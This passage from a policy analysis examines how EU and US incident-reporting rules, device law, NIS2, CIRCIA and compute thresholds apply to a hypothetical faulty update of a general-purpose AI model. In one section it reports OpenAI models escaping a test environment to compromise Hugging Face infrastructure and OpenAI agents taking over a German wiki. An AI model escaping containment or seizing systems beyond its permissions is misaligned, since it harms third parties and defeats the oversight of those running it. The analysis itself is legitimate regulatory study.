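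Over the next week, the flaw does several kinds of harm:

- A chatbot user pastes in a long medical history that ends with a new pain in the chest. The chatbot suggests rest, and the user has a heart attack.
- The hospital tool overlooks an allergy on the last page of a patient's notes, and the patient goes into shock.
- At both distributors, the assistant misses the latest readings from a substation. Operators follow its advice and switch off the wrong lines, and each area loses power for six hours.
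- The benefits office rejects several hundred valid claims, because the medical certificates are at the end of the files.

Nothing happens at the intelligence unit, which has its own copy, until it installs the new version two months later.

### Who must report what

Six sets of rules could require someone to report part of this:

| Rule | Who reports to whom | How fast | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
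| AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a systemic-risk model to the AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the code | Since August 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system to a national authority, or to the AI Office if it supervises the system | 15 days, 10 after a death, 2 for serious infrastructure disruption | Formally since August 2026, in practice from December 2027 or August 2028 |
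| EU Medical Device Regulation, Article 87 | Device manufacturer to a national device authority | 15 days, 10 after a death or unexpected serious deterioration, 2 for a serious public health threat | Yes |
| NIS2, Article 23 | Company in a listed sector to a national cybersecurity team or authority | Warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72 hours, final report a month later | Yes, through national laws |
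| FDA device reporting, 21 CFR part 803 | Manufacturer to the FDA. Hospital to the manufacturer, and also to the FDA after a death | Manufacturer: 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed. Hospital: 10 working days | Yes |
| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) | Infrastructure company to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | 72 hours, or 24 hours after a ransom payment | No |

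The reporting duty in Article 73 of the AI Act has formally applied since 2 August 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, shows that the omnibus did not postpone it. But the duty covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk start later, so providers seem to have nothing to report until then. The European Commission had expected reports to begin in August 2026 and had already published draft guidance and a reporting template.

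**The hospital.** In the EU, the software firm has to report the allergic reaction to the national device authority. Article 73 of the AI Act would add little even in 2028, because it leaves injuries from medical devices to device law and requires device makers to report only breaches of fundamental rights. Device law also covers failures that *might* have led to serious harm, while the AI Act's definition covers only incidents that did lead to harm. Under device law, the firm would therefore have to report the mistake even if a nurse had caught it in time.

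In the US, the tool is probably not a device, so neither the firm nor the hospital would have to report the injury to the FDA. If the firm had added scans to the tool the month before, both might have to report it.

**The blackouts.** Both EU distributors are probably large enough for NIS2 to apply without designation. They would have to send a warning within 24 hours if the blackouts are "incidents" under the directive, which defines these as events that compromise the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data, or of services offered through network and information systems. The electricity service failed, but it is less clear that bad advice from software that was running normally compromised a network service. The capital's distributor may also have to notify a separate authority under the CER Directive.

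From December 2027, the supplier might have to report the capital's blackout under Article 73 as well, if the assistant is high-risk. The two-day deadline for infrastructure applies only to a disruption that is "serious *and irreversible*", and this one ended after six hours. The supplier would still have to report any serious injury or property damage within 15 days, and any death within 10. It might not have to report even those, because Article 73(9) limits reporting to breaches of fundamental rights if another EU law imposes equivalent reporting duties on the provider, and the supplier is arguably a cloud company under NIS2. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the draft guidance covers how Article 73 interacts with other reporting duties, but the supplier would first need to know whether it falls under NIS2.

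**The benefits office.** The wrongful rejections could be serious incidents if they break EU rules that protect fundamental rights, such as those against discrimination. Because the supplier made both the model and the assistant, it would report to the AI Office, which must then inform the authority in the country where the supplier or its representative is based. If the representative is in Ireland and the claimants live in Poland, the Irish authority gets the information automatically. Under the ordinary procedure, the supplier would have reported to the country where the incident occurred.

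**The chatbot.** Article 55 is the only rule in the table that clearly covers the heart attack. It applies to serious incidents, which the Act defines to include those involving any AI system, high-risk or not. On that wording, Article 55 fills part of the gap left by the device definition, and also covers the rural blackout if someone was seriously hurt. In either case, the supplier has to find out about the incident before it can report it.

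### What a supplier has to know

The code of practice sets more specific deadlines for reporting incidents under Article 55. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), developers have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The 15 days start when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The Future of Life Institute (2025) adds that developers must provide a root cause analysis, send updates every four weeks, and offer channels for customers and users to report incidents.

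The supplier does not learn from any of this that a patient in Lyon went into shock. The hospital firm knows, but the code binds only the developers that sign it, and device law requires the firm to report to an authority, not to its model supplier. The firm would probably complain to the supplier if it suspected the model. But it has not changed its own product, and it may first suspect a badly scanned page of notes.

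Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 show that the threshold for reporting is uncertain even when the developer knows what happened. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) considers this incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal one it had never released, and the duties in Article 55 start only when a developer places a model on the market, as TNW notes in *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

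*OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), published by TNW, covers OpenAI's report that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and filled it with their own messages. The Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had reported this, but did not name the legal provision that required it. Hennis notes that nobody had died and no infrastructure had failed, so the episode doesn't obviously meet the Act's definition of a serious incident. The code also tells developers to consider near misses, which the Act doesn't mention, when they reassess risks.

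OpenAI knew about strange behaviour that had caused little measurable harm, whereas the supplier in the example has caused a great deal of harm and may not know about it.

### The American reports

CIRCIA would not help yet. CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, a year after the statutory deadline. Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* on 10 November that the rule was still pending and that only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA.

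The law might not cover the update even after the rule takes effect. Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) describes the rule as a duty to report "major hacks", and under the statute an incident must endanger a system or its information "without lawful authority". Both utilities had authorised the supplier to update the model. A lawyer could argue that they had not authorised a *faulty* update, but the definition fits an intruder much better. CISA's new reporting form, as Mascellino describes it, has questions about hacking, malware, insiders and social engineering, none of which covers a model that skips pages.

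A utility with a more conventional cyber incident has the opposite problem. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* explains that the utility may have to report to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition.

The US also has no general federal counterpart to Article 55. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025. Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to report "critical safety incidents", such as deaths caused by a loss of control over a model, but that category probably doesn't include an assistant skipping pages.

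### Would any authority see the common cause?

The national cybersecurity team would probably make the first connection. After two electricity distributors in one country reported blackouts on the same day, the team would look for an attack. It might soon find that both control rooms used the same assistant, but it would have no particular reason to ask a hospital about allergies.

The device authority would hear about the patient one or two weeks later, perhaps with no mention of the model. The benefits office might learn of its mistakes only after months of appeals. National authorities send ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, summaries of NIS2 incidents every three months, but the data are anonymised and aggregated, so they are unlikely to identify a model.

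The European Commission is better placed than any national authority because the AI Office is part of it. It would receive the supplier's reports under Article 55 and, from December 2027, those about the benefits office. Article 73(11) also requires national authorities to notify the Commission immediately of "any serious incident". Read literally, this might include the patient's injury, since device authorities will normally enforce the AI Act for devices too. But that reading is odd because the preceding paragraph of Article 73 leaves those injuries to device law.

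Article 73 doesn't expressly require a report to name the underlying model. If a national authority suspects a problem with the model but can't get information about it, Article 75(3) lets the authority ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. That procedure is for investigations of high-risk systems, so it wouldn't help with the chatbot or the rural distributor.

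The AI Office compares incidents. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the Office presented an overview of them to the AI Act Advisory Forum, and the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about theirs. But the Office can only compare the incidents it hears about. In the example, it would get the clearest picture from an Article 55 report in which the supplier described the flaw and listed the affected customers. The supplier could write that report only after discovering the common cause itself.

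No US authority would know about all the failures. The FDA might receive nothing, CISA is looking for hackers, and the benefits office's monitoring is internal. Utilities would probably tell the Department of Energy about large blackouts. The intelligence unit might then install the faulty version without knowing that it had already harmed people elsewhere.

Speed also matters for preserving evidence. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission asks developers to track information continuously because early signs of an incident are often scattered and easily lost or overwritten. If the supplier replaces the faulty version on Friday because of an unrelated complaint, the hospital firm may never reproduce the mistake.

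### Definitions or missing information

One way to find the source of each misfit is to ask whether the misfit would remain if every company and authority knew everything about the model and its customers.

The gaps would remain because they come from the definitions. Even if everyone knew that the chatbot had contributed to a heart attack, it still wouldn't be a medical device. The rural distributor's assistant would still be outside the high-risk category, the hospital tool would still be outside FDA oversight, and a six-hour blackout would still count as reversible.

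Double coverage would also remain, though complying would take less work. In the EU, the hospital firm must comply with both device law and the AI Act, and the capital's blackout could require reports under NIS2, the CER Directive and two articles of the AI Act. Shared information would make the reports easier to write, but each law would still require its own.

The definitions also cause changes in legal status. A letter makes the rural distributor's assistant eligible for the high-risk category, and one advert makes the health feature a device. A newly designated distributor does not have to tell the supplier, but with better information the supplier would at least know about the change.

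Much of the difficulty with duties that fall on the wrong party, by contrast, would disappear. The hospital firm has to investigate the allergic reaction, but the supplier knows what changed on Monday. The supplier has to report serious incidents, but the hospital firm knows about the patient. The AI Act requires the supplier to keep its documentation for system builders up to date, and to agree with the maker of a high-risk system on the information and access the maker needs. Neither rule expressly requires the supplier to warn anyone immediately about a bad update. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues from the Hugging Face case that information-sharing requirements need to improve.

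Part of this fourth problem would remain even with perfect information. The hospital firm could know exactly what was wrong with the model and still be unable to retrain it.

### Steel, electricity and operating systems

A sceptic could object that this is ordinary. The same steel goes into scalpels, pylons and tanks, and nobody thinks the law misfits steel because only the scalpel is a medical device. Electricity supplies hospitals, homes and radar stations, and Windows runs on hospital workstations, control-room computers and military laptops.

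The objection is right about much of the table. Legal status commonly depends on use, so identical weights can reasonably be exempt in an intelligence unit and regulated in a benefits office. Similarly, a steel mill doesn't need to comply with medical device law just because some of its customers make scalpels. The scalpel maker chooses the steel, tests it and answers for the result. The same division of responsibility can work well for a hospital tool with a narrow task and a fixed model version.

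But the scalpel maker can rely on a specification. It orders a particular grade of steel, the mill certifies the batch's composition and strength, and a laboratory can check both. A buyer of a general-purpose model gets benchmark scores and a description of known limitations, but can't tell from them whether the model will notice an allergy on page forty. The maker of the finished tool can write its own specification and test the model against it, but it can test only some of the questions the model will answer.

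Steel also stays the same after delivery. If a batch is bad, the mill can trace the buyers by batch number, and scalpels from earlier batches are unaffected. The supplier's update changed products that doctors and operators were already using, on the same day.

Electricity is a better comparison for that kind of failure, because a fault at the source can reach every customer at once. Hospitals and control rooms have generators for this, which they can prepare partly because a power cut is obvious and the supply has a simple specification. European households get 230 volts at 50 hertz, within set limits, and a meter can detect a deviation immediately. The assistant still answered fluently after the faulty update, so nobody had a reason to switch to a backup. Electricity also has its own body of law, which regulates the common supply rather than leaving everything to the makers of appliances.

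Operating systems are the closest comparison to general-purpose AI models. Their vendors update them centrally, they run in every kind of organisation, and the CrowdStrike failure showed that one faulty update to widely used software can stop airlines and hospitals at the same time. The FDA already holds device manufacturers responsible for off-the-shelf software that they don't control. The problem that central updates create for users of general-purpose models is therefore a familiar one.

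The comparison with an operating system is weaker when it comes to what the software does. An operating system may crash or lose a file, but it isn't normally used to decide which lines to switch off or to diagnose a patient. Its vendor can document what each function is supposed to do, and engineers can usually trace a bug to specific code. A model's developer can list the changes it made in training, but not every answer those changes will affect.

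These differences also depend on how a company uses the model. If a hospital firm keeps a fixed version, limits it to one task and tests it thoroughly, the model is fairly close to an ordinary component. The chatbot has the least in common with steel, because it takes any question and changes whenever the supplier updates it. Fewer of the borrowed rules apply to it than to the other uses.

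## Proposed ways to fix the boundaries

Legislators could regulate the model itself, regardless of how it is later used, as the EU, California and New York have begun to do. They could also keep classifying products but change the test, make suppliers share more information, specify which law takes precedence where two overlap, or keep the old categories and let regulators update them through guidance. These approaches can be combined, and the EU is trying most of them at once.

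### Regulating the model itself

Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform many distinct tasks and can be built into many products. The definition doesn't mention purpose, so a developer can't avoid it by changing how it markets the model. Developers of these models must write documentation for the AI Office and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

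Generality is hard to check, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a proxy. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A model trained with 10^24 operations that can only transcribe speech, for example, exceeds the compute threshold but isn't general-purpose. The Stack reported in July 2025 that the research group Epoch AI had found at least 201 models above the compute threshold and another 126 that might be.

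The AI Act places heavier duties on developers of models that pose systemic risk. It presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training uses more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross this threshold, which can be before training starts. It must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer can argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, but the Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason to drop the classification. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, for example because they have wide reach, which the Act presumes once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

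The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their market access and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

Model-level rules put duties on the only company that can retrain the model, and those duties don't depend on how the model is advertised or on the customer's status. They also make someone responsible for a general chatbot that no product law covers. But the heavier duties concern systemic risks, so they may not cover errors such as a model skipping the last page of a patient's notes.

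### When someone modifies a model

According to the European Commission, a company that fine-tunes another developer's model becomes a provider itself only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

This test spares nearly everyone who fine-tunes a model, and the Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet it. But small modifications can have large effects. DLA Piper has seen institutions quickly change what open-weight models could do by fine-tuning them on fairly small data sets, using far less than a third of the original computing power.

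The threshold also depends on what the modifying company knows. Suppose the original model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. A company that knows this becomes a provider once it uses another 10^26 operations to modify the model. A company that doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it becomes a provider at a third of the systemic-risk threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is thirty times lower. If a developer keeps its figures secret, its customers may therefore become providers sooner.

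### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027, as amended by a bill that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended act as close to California's law. New York's original bill had also made training costs above $100 million a condition of coverage, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amendment instead reserves the heaviest duties for developers with high revenue.

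| | EU rules on systemic risk | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10^25 operations, which the developer can contest | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Every developer of such a model | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main duties | Evaluate models, reduce risks, secure models, report incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish reports on new models, report incidents | The same, plus register with a new state office |
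| Deadline for incident reports | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The state threshold matches one in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024) quotes. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but isn't a "frontier model" in either state.

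Both state laws focus on catastrophes. The New York State Assembly's text of the amendment, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A faulty update that led hospitals to overlook allergies wouldn't qualify, however many patients it harmed.

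The New York law does not cover companies that only host other developers' models or build products on them, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. A hospital software firm or an electricity company therefore still has to find its obligations in the rules for its own sector.

New York also brings back a form of the old purpose test by requiring developers to publish the "intended uses" of each frontier model. The FDA could count such a list as evidence of intended use, so a developer that includes "answering health questions" might help qualify its chatbot as a medical device. Developers therefore have a good reason to describe intended uses more vaguely.

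### How a compute threshold misclassifies

For an ordinary language model, the European Commission estimates training compute as 6 × P × D. P is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The Commission's own examples include two models on the wrong sides of the 10^23 line, if size is any guide to generality:

- A model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, took about 7.5 × 10^22 operations and falls below it.
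- A model with 600 million parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens, took about 1.3 × 10^23 and falls above it.

A small change in training can also push a model over the threshold of 10^25 operations. A model with 100 billion parameters takes 9.6 × 10^24 operations to train on 16 trillion tokens and 1.02 × 10^25 to train on 17 trillion. The extra 6% of text would hardly change what the model can do, but it brings the full set of systemic-risk duties. Estimates only need to be accurate to within 30%, so a developer could report 8 × 10^24 in good faith when the true figure was above the threshold.

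Distillation, in which a large model's outputs help to train a smaller one, causes a bigger error. Suppose training the large model took 2 × 10^26 operations, while generating its outputs and training the small model took 5 × 10^24. DLA Piper reads the guidelines as adding the large model's training to the total, but paragraph 122 says a developer need not count it. The small model is therefore at half the threshold, although it may have many of the large model's abilities. If the same company made both, the Commission might treat the small model as a version of the large one, because it regards a developer's later work on a model as part of that model's life. A different company could probably avoid that treatment.

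Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) argues that more training compute doesn't necessarily mean more risk, since data quality, model design and later optimisation also affect what a model can do. As a model developer, Cohere has an interest in lighter rules, but the distillation example supports its argument. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) adds that there is still no agreed method for deciding which activities to count.

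A fixed threshold can also become outdated. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April that tens of models would probably pass the 10^25 threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold but not work on other criteria for systemic risk.

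Raising the threshold could also cause a model to lose its systemic-risk status because competitors had released better ones, even though it remained just as useful to an attacker. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission confirms that this level will change.

Compute is still a reasonable first filter, though a poor basis for a final decision. Developers know roughly how much compute they will use before training begins, and no other measure of a model is available that early.

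### Capability or actual use instead of stated purpose

Legislators could continue to classify products but rely less on what the maker says each product is for. For example, they could treat a chatbot as a medical device if tests showed that it could diagnose disease, or if enough people used it for that.

Capability is hard to define. Uuk and colleagues compare four ways to decide whether a system is general-purpose: count the tasks it can do, measure how well it does them, test how easily it adapts to new ones, or look for abilities that emerge as models grow. The number of tasks depends on which list is used. An American database of occupations has one list of 19,500 tasks, in which "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them are separate, and another of about 300 broader activities. Uuk and colleagues also warn that developers may try to avoid scrutiny by misrepresenting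 what their systems can do. If medical device rules depended on capability, a developer might even make its chatbot worse at medicine to avoid them, while patients kept asking it about their symptoms.

A general-purpose model would also pass almost every such test. A chatbot that can diagnose disease can usually rank job applicants and grade essays too, so closing the gaps this way would put it under many laws at once, including those for uses that none of its customers want.

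Actual use is a more selective test. Suppose a chatbot has 40 million monthly users in the EU, and 2% of them ask it about symptoms. Under a rule based on the product's *main* use, it wouldn't be a medical product. A rule based on the number of people who use it this way would cover it, because 800,000 a month is a large number of patients. That number is the better guide to possible harm. But only the provider can count these people, it would have to analyse private conversations to do so, and nobody can count the users of a downloaded model.

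Timing is another difficulty, because regulators usually assess products before sale, when the products have no users. The Digital Services Act deals with this by having services publish user figures every six months and giving a newly designated service four months to comply. Regulators could similarly classify a chatbot by its stated purpose at launch and reclassify it later if people used it differently. In four months, the provider could add tests, warnings and monitoring, but couldn't choose new training data. The chatbot's first users would also have less protection than later ones.

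EU legislators have already combined purpose with observed behaviour in one rule. The 2026 omnibus bans AI systems intended to generate intimate images of real people without their consent. It also bans systems for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", if the provider hasn't taken adequate precautions. An inspector can check whether the outcome is reproducible by trying to generate the images, whatever the provider's terms of service say. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

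A similar rule could depend on whether a chatbot reliably gives users personal diagnoses. But blocking non-consensual images takes away nothing that customers may lawfully want, whereas blocking health advice could hurt people who have no doctor to ask. Legislators would probably need to set lighter medical duties for general chatbots, because providers might otherwise block the advice.

### Who would do the testing

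The AI Office is the obvious body to test models in the EU, but it is small. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The New York Times reported that about 40 people work in its AI safety unit (cited in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Teams of this size could hardly test every model for use in medicine, recruitment and grid control as well as for systemic risks.

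Outside evaluators could do some of the oversight. The New York State Senate bill *An Act to amend the general business law* defines third-party verifiers, whom large developers would hire to check that they follow their own safety frameworks. A developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily, and the verifier would depend on the developer for income. A separate bill from May 2026, also titled *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), addresses the first problem by setting minimum standards for the frameworks.

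### Making suppliers share what they know

The AI Act already requires developers to give documentation to companies that build on their models, while the FDA's proposed equivalent for medical devices is voluntary.

The AI Act exempts free and open-source models without systemic risk from its documentation duty. A hospital software firm can study such a model's weights, but it can't learn from them where the training data came from or which failures the developer found. The European Commission interprets the exemption narrowly, excluding models whose licence forbids commercial use or requires an extra licence above a certain number of users.

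There is also no official standard for this documentation. The European Parliament's research service notes that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. Developers can use the code of practice, but following it doesn't give them the legal presumption of compliance that following an official standard would.

Contracts can be more specific than the Act. A large hospital group might negotiate a fixed model version, a month's notice of changes and a named engineer as a contact. A small software firm usually has to accept the developer's standard terms, so it would gain most from a legal minimum. The law could require a version number for every model, notice before a change, and an immediate warning to all customers about any serious flaw.

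The duty would have to apply to both the supplier and its customers. After the faulty update, for example, the hospital software firm would have needed to report the missed allergy to the supplier, which could then have asked its other customers whether their documents were losing pages too.

Requiring suppliers to disclose more helps when a duty falls on the wrong company, but it doesn't change what counts as a medical device or critical infrastructure. It could also make suppliers less willing to serve regulated customers. Under Article 25, a supplier that clearly forbids high-risk uses doesn't have to help a customer who ignores the ban, so stronger disclosure duties would give suppliers another reason to forbid those uses.

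### Deciding which law or authority comes first

Overlaps are easier to fix than gaps, because legislators can decide which law or authority takes priority. The European Union did this for supervision in the omnibus. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had exclusive power to enforce the AI Act against two groups of systems. The first is systems whose provider, or a company in the same corporate group, also developed the underlying model. The second is systems that are, or are part of, a very large platform or search engine designated under the DSA. The Office can demand access to a system, restrict or recall it, inspect premises, order a company to keep data, and make a company's promises legally binding.

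The AI Office's exclusive power has limits. In the first group, national authorities still supervise regulated products, critical infrastructure, AI used in the administration of justice, and some systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. They also supervise most customers, so if a benefits office uses an assistant from the model's developer, the AI Office supervises the developer and a national authority supervises the benefits office. A national authority that suspects the developer can ask the AI Office to act, but may wait up to four months to hear whether it will.

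The omnibus lists no exceptions for the second group. Suppose a designated search engine is a chatbot built on its provider's own model, and a new health feature makes it a medical device. A national authority would normally supervise a medical device under the AI Act, but the AI Office has exclusive power over designated search engines. This rule was meant to settle who is in charge, but it creates new room for dispute here. Read literally, the omnibus gives the case to the AI Office, while national device authorities continue to enforce device law.

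The omnibus also makes the DSA's risk assessment the "first point of entry" for assessing AI in designated services. But its recitals require the company's consent before officials can use information gathered under one of the two laws to enforce the other. This is awkward because the Commission enforces both laws, and a company under investigation has little reason to consent.

Lena-Maria Böswald, a policy researcher whose analysis Uuk summarises, prefers coordinated enforcement. Böswald regards the DSA as the main law for risks from ChatGPT's design and use, and the AI Act as necessary for duties on the model. Böswald thinks neither law can replace the other, so the two enforcement teams should connect their risk assessments and develop a shared risk matrix. This would avoid the gap that can open when the law with priority doesn't cover a risk, but companies would still have two sets of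 duties.

New York mostly lets duties accumulate, but the New York State Assembly's text makes an exception for incident reports. The state can accept compliance with a federal reporting rule at least as strict as its own, and the developer then sends the state a copy of its federal report. This reduces paperwork and keeps both authorities informed, but it requires a federal rule that doesn't yet exist.

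### Keeping the old categories

The main argument for keeping the old categories is that existing regulators have expertise that a few dozen people at the AI Office can't match. Device regulators have decades of reports about how products injure patients, and electricity regulators know which faults spread through a grid. Someone has to examine each use in any case, because skipping a page is harmless when a model reads a restaurant review but dangerous when it reads a patient's notes. Regulators can also change guidance quickly. The FDA, for example, did not wait for Congress before relaxing its approach to software that recommends a single treatment.

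A new category also creates its own boundary disputes while the old ones continue. The Commission needed more than thirty pages to explain what a general-purpose model is, who provides it and how to count its training compute. DLA Piper points out that the Commission also raised the lower compute threshold from 10^22 to 10^23 operations between the draft and final guidelines. A hospital software firm still has to work out whether it makes a medical device, and now also whether its fine-tuning has made it a model provider.

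Industry groups defend versions of this position for medical devices. AdvaMed considers the FDA's existing powers sufficient, and MedTech Europe wanted the EU to put its AI requirements into device law. The British government's 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, took a similar approach across the whole economy, leaving AI to existing regulators. A year later the government accepted that developers of the most capable general-purpose systems might eventually need binding rules of their own. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) accuses the EU of overregulating high-risk AI and calls the omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real". This is an argument for lighter rules, which could be organised by sector or by model.

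Legislators in California, New York and the EU have decided that the most capable models need their own rules, and some developers agree. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, reports that Amodei has called for third-party evaluators and an antitrust waiver so that companies can coordinate on safety. Constantin notes that the EU had already put much of this into law in August 2025. Large developers can afford outside evaluation more easily than their smaller competitors, but that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

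The case for model-level rules is strongest when many products share a flaw. A medical device regulator can't order a developer to retrain a model that isn't a device, and an electricity regulator may not know that twenty utilities depend on the same model. Guidance also can't extend a category beyond what its statute allows, so the EU's medical device authorities would still have to start from the purpose stated by a chatbot's maker.

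Existing model-level rules don't yet make full use of that advantage, because they may not cover an ordinary defect that spreads through hospitals and control rooms. How much the rules should expand depends partly on how often harm comes from a flaw in a shared model rather than from the way one company built its product. Nobody has good figures on this, because incident reports don't have to name the underlying model.
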